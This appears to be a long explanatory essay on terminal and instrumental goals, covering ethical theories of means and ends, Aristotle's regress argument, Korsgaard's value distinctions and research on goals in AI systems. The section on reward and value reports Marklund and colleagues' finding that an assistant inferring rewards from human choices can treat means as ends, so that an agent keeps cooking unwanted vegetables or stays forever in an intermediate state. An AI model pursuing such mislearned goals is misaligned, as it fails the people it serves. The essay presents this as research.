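# Terminal and instrumental goals, the ethics of means and ends, and whether intelligence brings moral behaviour

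## Ends, means and the ethical theories that judge them

A terminal goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it expects the goal to lead to something else it wants. Suppose Ana takes a second job to pay for her father's heart operation. She cares about the job only for the wages, and about the wages only because they will pay the hospital. She would want her father to recover even if nothing further came of it. The job and the wages are instrumental goals, and her father's recovery is a terminal one. Moral philosophers have used some version of this distinction since Plato and Aristotle, and writers on artificial intelligence now use it to describe what machines might pursue.

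Terminal and instrumental goals are harder to tell apart than Ana's case suggests, and the distinction matters to ethics. If an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences, it is unclear whether the means to a good enough end can ever be wrong. Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether reason can choose ends or only find the means to them. The answer affects whether to expect a more intelligent agent to behave more morally or only to get what it wants more often.

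### End, means, goal and value

An end is what an agent aims at, and a means is what the agent does or uses to bring it about. Ana's means include things she does, such as working nights, and things she uses, such as money. The same thing can be both an end and a means. Ana works nights to get money, so the money is the end of that work, and it is also a means to the operation. Calling something a means only describes its role in someone's plan and does not criticize it.

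"Goal" means much the same as "end", though people tend to use it for ends that guide a series of acts. A goal need not be precise. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what it takes to control AI systems, gives the example of a research department whose goal is "progress", although nobody knows in advance what the result will be. A mathematician may likewise set out to prove a theorem without yet knowing which one. Some goals have never been put into words, so observers have to infer them from what the agent does.

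"Value" has two uses. A person's values are facts about that person. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines them as "systematic preferences", criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. A few of these criteria are absolute, like the conviction that parents should always care for their children. Most are weighed against others, as when a shopper prefers the more sustainable product but also wants a safe one. The value of a thing is how good it is. "Ana values her father's health" and "her father's health has value" are separate claims, because people sometimes value worthless things and overlook good ones.

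### What Ana wants, what is worth wanting, and what she may do

What Ana wants for its own sake is a question about her psychology, and the answer might surprise her. She may want her father to recover mainly so that he can keep looking after her children, in which case his recovery is closer to an instrumental goal than she thought.

What is worth wanting for its own sake is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) approaches it by asking repeatedly why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. If we then ask what is good about pleasure, sooner or later we can only answer that it just is. When one thing is good because of another, the chain must eventually reach something that is good for its own sake, meaning that its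 goodness comes from nothing else.

If the argument works, it shows that some goodness does not derive from anything else, but not how many such goods there are. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself. The philosopher William Frankena's list includes life, consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and a good reputation. Something can also be good *for* someone without being good in itself. Health is good for a villain, yet one might deny that the villain's health is a good thing overall.

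Wanting something does not make it worth wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* mentions a person who would prefer to spend a lifetime learning to write as small as possible. That could be a genuine terminal goal without being worth having. Writers easily confuse the two. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, for instance, gives happiness as a possible terminal goal "for a hedonist philosopher". But the hedonist's claim is about what is good, and it could be true even if nobody pursued happiness for its own sake.

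The last question is which acts are right. Ana's terminal goal may be worthwhile, but she could still pursue it wrongly, for example by taking the money from the till of the shop where she works. Most people would condemn that, but they would disagree about why, and their disagreement reflects the main division in ethical theory.

### Consequentialism

Consequentialists derive which acts are right from what is good. In its most general form, consequentialism is the view that normative properties, such as rightness and wrongness, depend only on consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The best-known version is the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain for everyone than any alternative open to the agent. The encyclopedia's entry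 on consequentialism divides this doctrine into eleven claims. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can reject one, such as the claim that pleasure is the only good, and keep others. The claims that bear on means and ends are dependence on consequences alone, maximizing, and agent-neutrality.

Classic utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences alone. Suppose Ana has promised her brother that she will pay half of the hospital bill. A classic utilitarian would consider that her brother might fall into debt and stop trusting her if she broke the promise, but would give no further weight to the fact that she made it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines an action's consequences as everything the action brings about, including the action itself. This total can be called the action's "outcome".

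Taken strictly, the claim doesn't specify which consequences are good, or even whether their goodness is what matters. It would include the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses to show how broad the definition is. Nearly all actual consequentialists hold the stronger view that an act's rightness depends on how good its consequences are compared with those of its alternatives. From here on, "consequentialism" without a qualifier means this stronger view.

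**Maximizing.** On a maximizing view, the right act is the one with the best consequences, and every other act is wrong. If some other use of Ana's time and money would do slightly more good than her plan, her plan is wrong. Critics find this too demanding, because it implies that someone who buys a $100 pair of shoes acts wrongly if giving the money to charity would save a life, and that most people act wrongly on most days. Some utilitarians accept that conclusion. Others still judge acts only by their consequences but stop maximizing. "Satisficing" consequentialists require only that an act produce enough good, and "scalar" consequentialists rank acts from better to worse without setting a point at which they become wrong.

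A ranking of outcomes is **agent-neutral** if it is the same from everyone's standpoint. Suppose the money for Ana's father's operation could instead pay for operations on two strangers, each of whom would benefit as much as he would. If the outcome with two recoveries is better, an agent-neutral view requires Ana to rank it higher too, even though her father would go untreated. Agent-neutrality requires only that Ana's ranking and a stranger's agree. The idea that the strangers count as much as her father comes from a separate claim among the eleven, the equal consideration of everyone's benefits.

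In *Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling distinguish agent-neutral theories, which give everyone one common aim, from agent-relative theories, which give different people different aims. Egoism is agent-relative, since it tells me to pursue my welfare and you to pursue yours. Suppose that if I produce ten units of good, you will produce none, and if I produce five, you will produce six. The common aim of maximizing the good requires me to produce five, even though my own contribution is then smaller, because the total is eleven rather than ten. Likewise, if parents' care for their children is what has value, a parent with this common aim must neglect his own children whenever doing so would increase the total amount of parental care in the world.

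Philosophers disagree about whether a theory must be agent-neutral to count as consequentialist. Those who think so point out that many self-described critics of consequentialism are attacking agent-neutrality instead. Others, including Jonathan Bennett and John Broome, prefer a wider definition, and some consequentialists, such as Amartya Sen and Douglas Portmore, have developed theories on which an outcome can be worse from the agent's standpoint than from an observer's. The wider definition seems more useful because it separates consequentialism from agent-neutrality, and either can be true without the other. The combination can be called agent-neutral consequentialism. Philosophers also speak of agent-neutral *reasons* and *principles*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for action* (2011) describes three main, incompatible ways of drawing the distinction. In what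 follows, agent-neutrality is a feature of how a theory ranks outcomes.

### Deontology

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong, or required, for reasons other than the value of their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts it with consequentialism on this point. In the most familiar versions of deontology, some choices are wrong no matter how good their effects.

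Suppose Ana could pay for the operation by emptying the savings account of a rich customer who would never notice. A deontologist can agree that this would make the world better, since one man would live and nobody would be visibly worse off, and still hold that she must not do it. On this view, a choice is right because it conforms to a moral norm. Each agent has to obey the norm, but does not have to bring about as much obedience to it as possible.

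McNaughton and Rawling divide the distinctive features of deontology into three kinds. *Constraints* are prohibitions, for example on lying, torture and killing the innocent, that limit what people may do even for good ends. Deontologists disagree about how strict constraints are. Kant held that it would be wrong to lie even to prevent a murder, while others allow breaking a constraint if that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. *Duties of special relationship* arise from promises, friendship and family ties. Ana did not choose to be her father's daughter, but on this view she owes him something that she does not owe the two strangers. *Options* are permissions to do less good than one could. At some point, though it is hard to say where, a person has done their duty, and doing more is admirable but not obligatory.

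The second and third of these make deontology look closer to ordinary opinion than maximizing consequentialism is. Many people think that a parent may save his own child even if that means not saving two others, and a deontologist can say the same of Ana and her father without calculating which policy does more good. Consequentialists can reply that people usually know best how to help those close to them, and that families that count on support suffer when it stops, so impartial concern for everyone may itself recommend a good deal of partiality. In practice, the two theories agree about many acts but give different reasons for them.

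Deontologists do not claim that consequences are irrelevant. In 1930, W. D. Ross included promoting the good in his list of basic duties, along with keeping promises and not harming others. He thought people have to use judgement to weigh conflicting duties, since no higher rule decides between them. He disagreed with consequentialists about whether promoting the good is the only basic consideration.

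### Expected value

So far Ana has known what would follow from each of her choices. Usually an agent knows only that various outcomes are more or less likely. The standard way to compare acts in that situation is by their expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. With two possible outcomes, of values v₁ and v₂ and probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected value is

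p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂.

McNaughton and Rawling borrow an example from Donald Regan in which one act is sure to produce nine units of value and the other has an even chance of producing ten or nothing. In Ana's story, the surgeon could offer her father a similar choice between two operations. The first is certain to give him nine more good years, while the second has a 50% chance of giving him ten and a 50% chance of giving him none. If each good year counts equally, the second operation has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the first, at 9, is clearly the better choice.

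In Regan's example, the risky act would in fact have produced ten, though the person choosing did not know this. If actual consequences decide what is right, the risky act was right and the sensible choice was wrong. McNaughton and Rawling describe a form of consequentialism in which what an agent ought to do, given the information available, can turn out to be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes the pill that any responsible doctor would choose, but it harms the patient because of a rare and previously unknown virus. Some consequentialists say that such an act is objectively wrong but morally right. Others define rightness by the consequences one could reasonably expect, so in their view the doctor did nothing wrong in any sense. Both sides can advise the doctor to go by the expected results, so they disagree more about how to judge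 the act than about how to choose.

The calculation takes the values of the outcomes as given, so a thief who wants only money can use it just as well as Ana can, and perhaps better.

### Intelligence

Unless otherwise noted, "intelligence" here means this skill of working out what leads to what and choosing accordingly. The usage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a richer sense, in which certain preferences are irrational in themselves. Some writers find this definition of intelligence too narrow. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon contrast it with a general intelligence that can reflect on its goals and revise them, and Heylighen argues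 that an intelligence cut off from values would face more possibilities than it could ever search. A link between intelligence and moral conduct is easier to defend if intelligence includes the ability to criticise one's own goals, whereas the narrow definition requires a separate argument for the link.

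## What makes a goal terminal or instrumental

Ana works nights for the wages, and she wants the wages to pay for her father's operation. David Hume gives a similar example in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man says that he exercises to keep his health, and that he wants his health because sickness is painful. If someone then asks why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Avoiding pain is an ultimate end for him, which means that he doesn't want it for the sake of anything else.

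Hume's man may also answer that he wants health so he can work, work so he can earn money, and money because it buys pleasure. Exercise then serves two ultimate ends, freedom from pain and pleasure, so one goal can lie on several chains at once. Hume thinks it absurd to ask for a reason beyond pleasure. He argues that one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another, so people must want something for its own sake. He takes this to show that reason alone never supplies ultimate ends.

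### Aristotle's regress argument

Aristotle had used a similar argument about two thousand years earlier. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* opens with a chain of crafts in which bridle-making serves horsemanship and horsemanship serves the art of war. People want the end of the master craft more than the ends of the crafts below it, because they pursue the lower ends for its sake. In the next chapter Aristotle claims that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, since otherwise the process would continue to infinity and "our desire would be empty and vain". Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

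- If we chose everything for the sake of something else, our purposes would go on for ever.
- If our purposes went on for ever, our desire would be empty and vain.
- Our desire is not empty and vain.

A chain of purposes could run in a circle instead of going on for ever. A man might exercise to stay healthy, stay healthy to work, and work to pay for his gym. He chooses each thing for the sake of another, yet he has only three goals. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, points out this gap in Aristotle's argument and lists several commentators who seem to have missed it. Michael Wedin, one of Aristotle's defenders, replies that Aristotle counts a process that returns to its starting point as infinite. Vranas answers that something chosen because of itself would then be a circle with one member and would also count as infinite, yet Aristotle plainly accepts that we choose some things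 that way.

Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe have a better reply. The man in the circle could get everything he desires and still gain nothing he really wants, since he wants none of it for its own sake. That seems right if he doesn't enjoy exercise, health or work. But if he enjoys the work, he wants it for its own sake as well as to pay the gym fees.

It is less clear why an endless chain would make desire empty. Someone whose desires formed such a chain would keep getting things he wanted, each of which would help him get the next, but he would never get anything he wanted for itself. Perhaps Aristotle means no more than that. The premise is more plausible as a claim about human beings, because nobody can have infinitely many purposes in mind. The claim that our desire is *not* empty has the least support. A pessimist might say that desire is empty in most lives, and Wedin himself thinks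 the claim is implausible to anyone not already versed in virtue.

If we accept the premises and set aside circles of things that nobody enjoys, the argument shows that people want at least one thing for more than what it leads to. Aristotle needs a stronger conclusion, because he is looking for the chief good, a single end for the sake of which we want everything else. Critics including Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach accuse him of a simple logical mistake here. As Green, in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, describes the charge, he moves from "every pursuit aims at some good" to "there is some one good at which all pursuits aim". In logical notation, with "Pxy" for "x aims at y", he moves from

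∀x∃y Pxy to ∃y∀x Pxy.

Each chain of goals ends somewhere, but it doesn't follow that they all end in the same place, just as every letter in a sorting office has an address but not all have the same one. Ana may work nights ultimately for her father's recovery and practise the piano for the pleasure of playing. Nothing so far shows that she wants both the recovery and the music for the sake of some third thing.

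Vranas thinks Aristotle does not make this mistake. On his reading, Aristotle supposes both that there is an end for which we want everything else and that there is an end we do not want for anything else. Together, these suppositions imply that exactly one end fits both descriptions. If E is the end for which we want everything else, then we want every other end for the sake of E, so only E can be wanted for nothing further. There cannot be a second end for which we want everything else, because we would then want E for the sake of that end, and E is wanted for nothing further.

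The proof is valid, but it assumes that all our pursuits have a common end, which is what a doubter would question. Aristotle supports this assumption by arguing that some crafts direct others and that politics directs them all, but this shows at most that someone has to coordinate the crafts. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* (2020), a conference abstract, suggests a more cautious reading, in which Aristotle describes the top of one branching tree of ends and leaves open the possibility of other trees. The distinction between terminal and instrumental goals doesn't require a single highest end. An agent can have many terminal goals, and they can conflict.

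### Means that are parts of their end

Aristotle thought that a goal could be both terminal and instrumental. He held that we choose honour, pleasure, understanding and virtue for themselves and also for the sake of happiness, which we never choose for anything else. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon had already allowed for goods that we want in both ways. Vranas borrows the example of someone who plays the cello for its own sake and also to contribute to a string quartet.

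This makes sense if "for the sake of happiness" can mean "as a part of happiness", and not only "as a cause of happiness", in the way that Ana's wages help to cause an operation. J. L. Ackrill argued in a 1974 lecture on *eudaimonia*, the Greek word usually translated as "happiness", that it often does. Buying a golf club is a means to playing golf, and it comes before the game. Putting is also for the sake of playing golf, but a golfer who is putting is already playing. In the same way, playing golf can be part of a good holiday rather than a cause of it. For Ackrill, happiness in Aristotle's sense consists of activities that people want for their own sake, so choosing them for the sake of happiness means choosing them as parts of a good life.

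David Wiggins applied a similar idea to deliberation. In Book III, Aristotle says that we cannot deliberate about the end, but only about the means. The Greek phrase translated as "means" is closer to "what is towards the end", and Wiggins argued that it covers the parts of an end as well as its causes. For example, a person who wants an interesting holiday has to decide what would count as one, such as walking in the Pyrenees, before she can work out how to get it. Aristotle's own examples better fit a narrower reading, in which deliberation is only a search for causes, since a doctor who takes healing as given is mostly looking for ways to cause it. But people often deliberate in the way Wiggins describes, whether or not he is right about Aristotle.

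Something chosen as part of an end is a constitutive means, and it may or may not also be a terminal goal. Tenen's *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (2022) mentions a cup of sugar that someone values for the sake of a cake. The sugar will be part of the cake, but the baker need not care about sugar, whereas Ackrill's golfer may well enjoy putting. Tenen also describes a miner who values a canary as a sign that the air is safe. The canary neither causes the safe air nor forms part of it, so "cause or part" doesn't cover every way people want one thing for the sake of another.

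### Utility, expected utility and belief

In ordinary English, "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from this pair in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), then describes a simple decision system that keeps the two kinds of wanting separate. The system has a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a *utility function* that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a function that gives the probability that each action leads to each outcome. It calculates each action's *expected utility* (EU) in the same way as the expected value in Ana's choice of operations, but uses the agent's own utilities in place of how good the outcomes really are. It then picks the action with the highest EU.

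In Yudkowsky's example the sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. The agent believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so

EU(penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

The agent gives her the penicillin. Now suppose the agent comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. We can represent this by swapping the two probabilities. Penicillin now has an expected utility of 0.3 and going without has 0.9, so the agent will try to keep the drug away from her. The utilities are still 1 and 0, and only the agent's beliefs have changed. For Yudkowsky, instrumental value depends entirely on these beliefs once the utility function is fixed.

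The system also shows the flaw in one argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher says that a mother helps her son only for the happiness it gives her. Someone points out that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the way of trucks, and the philosopher replies that such a mother must still have valued that choice above the others. But this only means that the choice had the highest expected utility, which is true of every choice the system makes. The philosopher's original claim was about which outcomes she gave high utility to, and we can't infer that from the reply, because an agent who acts on her own preferences can still prefer that someone else live.

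Yudkowsky notes that this simple version has no instrumental *goals*, because actions lead directly to outcomes. They return once the agent represents how some events cause others. If being in the car reliably leads to reaching the shop, the agent can plan in stages, first finding a way to reach the shop and then a way to get into the car. An instrumental goal is a shortcut that saves working out the whole plan each time, and a sensible agent drops it when the regularity fails. For example, an agent that wants to drive to the shop would not tear off the car's door with a steam shovel to get in, because the damaged car might not get it there.

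On this account, people can disagree about instrumental goals while sharing all their terminal ones. If two people both want less crime but disagree about whether banning guns would reduce or increase it, better evidence could in principle settle their dispute. Evidence alone would not settle a dispute between people who want different things for their own sake.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) develops the link between causes and instrumental value into a general theory. Vassend proposes that information about probability flows from causes to effects, while value flows from effects back to causes. Taking a headache pill is worth more to someone who has a headache only because she believes that the pill relieves headaches. If she learned that it did nothing, its worth to her should no longer depend on whether her head hurts. His rule is roughly that once we know a thing's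 direct effects, facts about anything that did not help to cause it should make no further difference to how we value it. For example, if a doctor already knows whether an antibiotic will relieve a patient's symptoms and whether it will cause a bad reaction, she can ignore the patient's risk factors for that reaction.

Like any plan, the rule can go wrong if someone has left out an effect. A patient can reasonably value her orange juice without thinking about her medication until she learns that the two interact badly. Vassend also goes beyond Yudkowsky in saying how utilities *should* fit causal beliefs, whereas standard decision theory accepts a person's preferences however oddly she arranges them.

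### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, has its own version of the distinction. The *reward* of a state is what the agent gets for being in it. The *value* of a state is that reward plus the rewards the agent can expect later, usually discounted for delay.

Suppose an agent moves through three states in order and then stops. The last state has a reward of 10 and the others have none. Each step of delay multiplies a later reward by 0.9. Working backwards,

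V(third) = 10

V(second) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

V(first) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

All three states have value, but only the third has a reward. If reward stands for what the agent wants for its own sake, being in the second state is a purely instrumental goal, because its value of 9 comes entirely from the reward that follows. Adding the three values together gives 27.1, but this counts the same reward three times. The backwards calculation is an instance of the Bellman recursion, a standard tool of reinforcement learning that Vassend derives as a special case of his rule.

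An observer can easily confuse reward with value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and choose them for her health. If the assistant wrongly assumes she likes the taste, it will keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. The problem is general because people choose with the future in mind. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by where those steps lead, a common method of learning rewards from their choices recovers the *value* of each state, up to a constant, instead of its reward.

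In the three-state chain, an observer who made this mistake would conclude that the second state has a reward of 9. If he then builds a second agent that does receive 9 there and can stay indefinitely, staying forever is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + ... = 90, while moving on is worth only 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. The second agent therefore stays and never reaches the only state that rewarded the first. Marklund and colleagues show a similar result for an agent that must pass through a slightly unpleasant state to reach a very good one, and then faces a long wait before it can try again. If the learned rewards include even a small share of value, and the wait is long enough and the very good state's reward large enough, the agent stays in the unpleasant state permanently. Their proof covers only that example, but they expect the same problem wherever good states are hard to revisit and the states leading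 to them are easy to stay in.

### Would you still want it if it led to nothing further?

A natural test for a terminal goal is to ask whether you would still want it if it led to nothing else. By this test, her father's recovery is a terminal goal for Ana, but her night job is not. Aristotle used the same test when he said that we would choose honour and understanding even if nothing resulted from them.

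A goal that passes the test is terminal, but it may also be instrumental. Ana may want her father to recover both for his own sake and so that he can look after her children. If she would not want something at all without its consequences, then it was purely instrumental, unless it is part of something larger. A golfer may not care about putting balls across an empty lawn, but want to putt as part of a game of golf. Putting doesn't cause the game, so asking what it leads to misses the reason he wants to do it.

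The test should also ask whether the agent would want the goal if it led to nothing further, not whether the agent would want it whatever it led to. A terminal goal can be outweighed by other terminal goals without becoming instrumental. Yudkowsky imagines that saving his sister with penicillin would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He says he would cry for a while, but he would not give her the penicillin. In one sense, then, his wanting her to live depends on the consequences, but it would be absurd to conclude that he only ever wanted it as a means to an Earth without black holes. The simple decision system treats "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" as one outcome with one utility. If her life adds 1 to that utility and the loss of the Earth subtracts a million, her life still counts for its full 1.

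The test requires imagining things that could hardly happen, such as a recovery with no effects on anyone. G. E. Moore similarly asked what we would judge to be good if it existed "in absolute isolation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm first built on Moore's test by asking about a world in which one state of affairs accounts for all the value. After critics attacked that version, he asked instead which attitude would fit someone who contemplated that state of affairs without regard to its circumstances or consequences. The same change helps with wanting. Ana can ignore the consequences of her father's recovery and notice whether she still cares about it, without having to picture a universe in which nothing else happens.

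Her answer may still be wrong. Yudkowsky thinks people have no complete record of which of their values came from which others, and that reconstructing one is "cognitive archaeology", prone to error. Someone who opposes crime may need a moment to see that he opposes it for the sake of the people it hurts. Others might apply the test from outside by watching what he does when opposing crime would not help those people.

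### Looking for instrumental goals in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to detect instrumental values in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the choices the models made. They repeatedly gave 23 models two short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and made each model pick the one it preferred. They then used the choices to estimate a utility for every description. The largest models' choices were fairly consistent, and fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three descriptions formed a cycle in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

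Mazeika and colleagues looked for instrumental values using 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. One starting state might have a 70% chance of leading to the good end state and the other a 20% chance. If the good end state is worth 10 and the bad one 0, an agent that values the starting states only for where they lead should value them at 7 and 2. For each scenario, they found the end-state rewards that best reproduced the model's utilities for all four states, then measured the remaining error. The error fell substantially as models became larger. It stayed high when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. They took this as evidence that the models value some outcomes as means to an end.

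The result shows that not every set of utilities would have fitted, but it doesn't show why these did. The method assumes that all the reward lies in the end states. A model trained to rank "working hard" favourably in its own right, at about the right height, would produce the same four numbers. Marklund and colleagues warn about this confusion of reward and value. A stricter experiment, suggested by the penicillin case, would be to convince the model that hard work now prevents promotion and see whether it ranks hard work lower. A high error under unrealistic probabilities doesn't establish that the ranking would change.

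The measure also depends on the size of the gaps between utilities, because a starting state has to come out at 7, not just somewhere between the two ends. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. Those judgements were about people's preferences, not the models' own, so they are only indirect evidence against Mazeika and colleagues, but they are a reason for caution about the exact size of the gaps. Some models also kept choosing "A", or kept choosing "B", whichever option the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders and treated such cases as indifference. They found that averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices, though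 it could still hide a habit that has nothing to do with preference.

A more serious doubt is whether the choices have much to do with behaviour, since the models only said which descriptions they preferred. Mazeika and colleagues checked this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, but the answers were still statements rather than actions. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models. The fitted rankings predicted new choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, so the orderliness seems to be real. Further experiments in the paper used the rankings as incentives and found what its subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap". *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies the tasks models actually choose, cites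 other recent work in which models' behaviour often differed from the values they reported.

Later researchers have tried to combine the two kinds of evidence. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models fifteen sets of choices adapted from economics and translates every option into an outcome before assigning it a utility. It then compares the resulting preferences with those inferred from how the models play strategic games. This follows Yudkowsky in attaching utility to outcomes rather than actions. The researchers still have to decide in advance which features of an outcome could matter to a model. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object to that step in general. Whether researchers look for goals in a system's behaviour or its internal states, they assume they can list the possible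 goals beforehand, so they would not recognise a terminal goal as one if nobody had thought to list it.

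## Goals and values that the two-way division does not fit

In *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued that how people value a thing is a separate question from where its goodness comes from. People can value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else, and its goodness can come from the thing itself or from some other source. Ana wants her father's recovery for its own sake, and she wants her wages for what they will buy. On Korsgaard's view, it does not follow that the recovery is good in itself or that the wages are good only because of something else.

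Philosophers often contrast "intrinsic" with "instrumental" value, but Korsgaard draws two separate distinctions, one between final and instrumental value and the other between intrinsic and extrinsic value. On her account, something could be worth wanting for its own sake even though its goodness depends on something outside it.

### Kant's good will and Moore's isolation test

Korsgaard found this combination in Kant. For Kant, only a good will is good without qualification, and its usefulness adds nothing to its worth. People want happiness for its own sake, but Kant thought an impartial observer could take no delight in the unbroken prosperity of someone with no trace of a good will. Happiness is then an end whose goodness depends on something outside it, a good will.

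*Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) describes several ways the value of happiness could depend on the good will. Happiness might help a good person to do her duty, she might deserve it, or her choosing it might be what makes it good. Korsgaard favours the last explanation. On her reading, people confer value on their ends by choosing them rationally, and "goodness, as it were, flows into the world from the good will". Langton thinks Kant's main reason was that a good person deserves happiness, and Kant's description of virtue as worthiness to be happy supports her.

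G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties. In his isolation test, we consider which things we would judge good if they existed entirely alone. Moore thought hedonism gave absurd answers to such questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that a hedonist has to prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty.

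The isolation test removes a thing's relations, so it can only detect goodness that doesn't depend on them. If happiness is good only when someone deserves it, happiness alone fails the test, yet it could still be worth wanting for its own sake in a world that contains good people. Moore could reply that the goodness belongs to a larger whole. He thought the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a beautiful object and a state of consciousness may each be worth little, while the consciousness of a beautiful object is worth a great deal. W. D. Ross agreed, and thought it better for a good person to be happy and a bad one unhappy than the other way round. The combination of goodness and happiness in one person might pass the isolation test even if happiness alone does not.

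Kant's view of happiness therefore doesn't settle the matter, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, raise a further problem. They accept Korsgaard's conclusion that final value can be extrinsic, but reject her argument from the "source" of value. A chess move is legal because of where the pieces stand, under rules that people adopted, but those rules are not a feature of the position. Similarly, things might be good only because people choose them, and people might still choose a thing purely for its internal features. Its value would then be intrinsic in Moore's sense. To support her conclusion, Korsgaard needs an example of something that is worth wanting for its own sake partly *because of* its relations to other things.

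Her two pairs also need revision. Pakaluk (2007), in *Distinguished Distinctions*, suspects a deeper problem because one pair concerns how people value things and the other concerns the value things have. Langton's solution applies both distinctions to how people value things and to the value things have. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone valued it, and a miser values money for its own sake although its value is instrumental. Langton also describes a husband who treasures his wedding ring because of his marriage. He does not value it for its own sake, and he does not value it for its effects, or at least not only for them. "Terminal goal" describes how someone values a thing, so money can be the miser's terminal goal without having final value.

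### The coat, the pen and the dress

Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, so they don't want it only for its warmth. Someone might put it on a list of things he has always wanted, next to adventure and peace of mind. But nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold. She concludes that people can value such things for their own sakes on the condition that they are useful.

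Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen has served its purpose, but Kagan suggests that the world is better for its existence and that destroying it would be a loss. The pen's internal features can't explain this, since an identical pen that Lincoln never used would not matter in the same way.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give another example, a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. One objection is that people value the dress as a means to feeling connected with her. They answer that the wish for a connection may explain how someone came to value the dress without being his reason for valuing it. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people value because no human has touched it, and would still value even if they could never visit.

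These examples persuaded many philosophers, and *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016) describes the view they support as "now widely accepted". Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the examples fail by the standards of the people who use them. One common definition says that a thing has final value only if it does not have that value because something else has value. Applied to the pen, his argument runs:

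- If the pen has final value, this is because it has instrumental value.
- If it has instrumental value, this is because something else has value, namely what it brought about.
- So if the pen has final value, this is because something else has value, which the definition forbids.

The coat fails in the same way, because its supposed final value depends on its usefulness. So does the dress, since it would not have the same value if Diana had been a villain. Tucker argues that all three objects also fail two other definitions. One requires that it be appropriate to care about the object for its own sake, and the other requires that the object add directly to the value of the world. He thinks the objects have sentimental value instead, which is always value *for* someone. Lincoln's pen seems to have more than sentimental value only because so many people have strong feelings about Lincoln.

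The argument may rule out too much. Being glad that a friend has recovered seems good for its own sake, partly because the recovery is good. If a thing's value can't be final when it depends on the value of something else, then this gladness has no final value, unless the recovery somehow counts as part of it. A defender of the pen's final value could say that one thing's value may depend on another's without merely reflecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves room for this by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental value. A means may have value that only reflects the value of its result, or, if the idea is coherent, value in its own right because it is a means.

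Tucker admits that his argument may not apply to a forest untouched by humans, because the forest's value does not obviously depend on the value of anything else. The forest therefore supports Korsgaard's side better than her own example, the coat.

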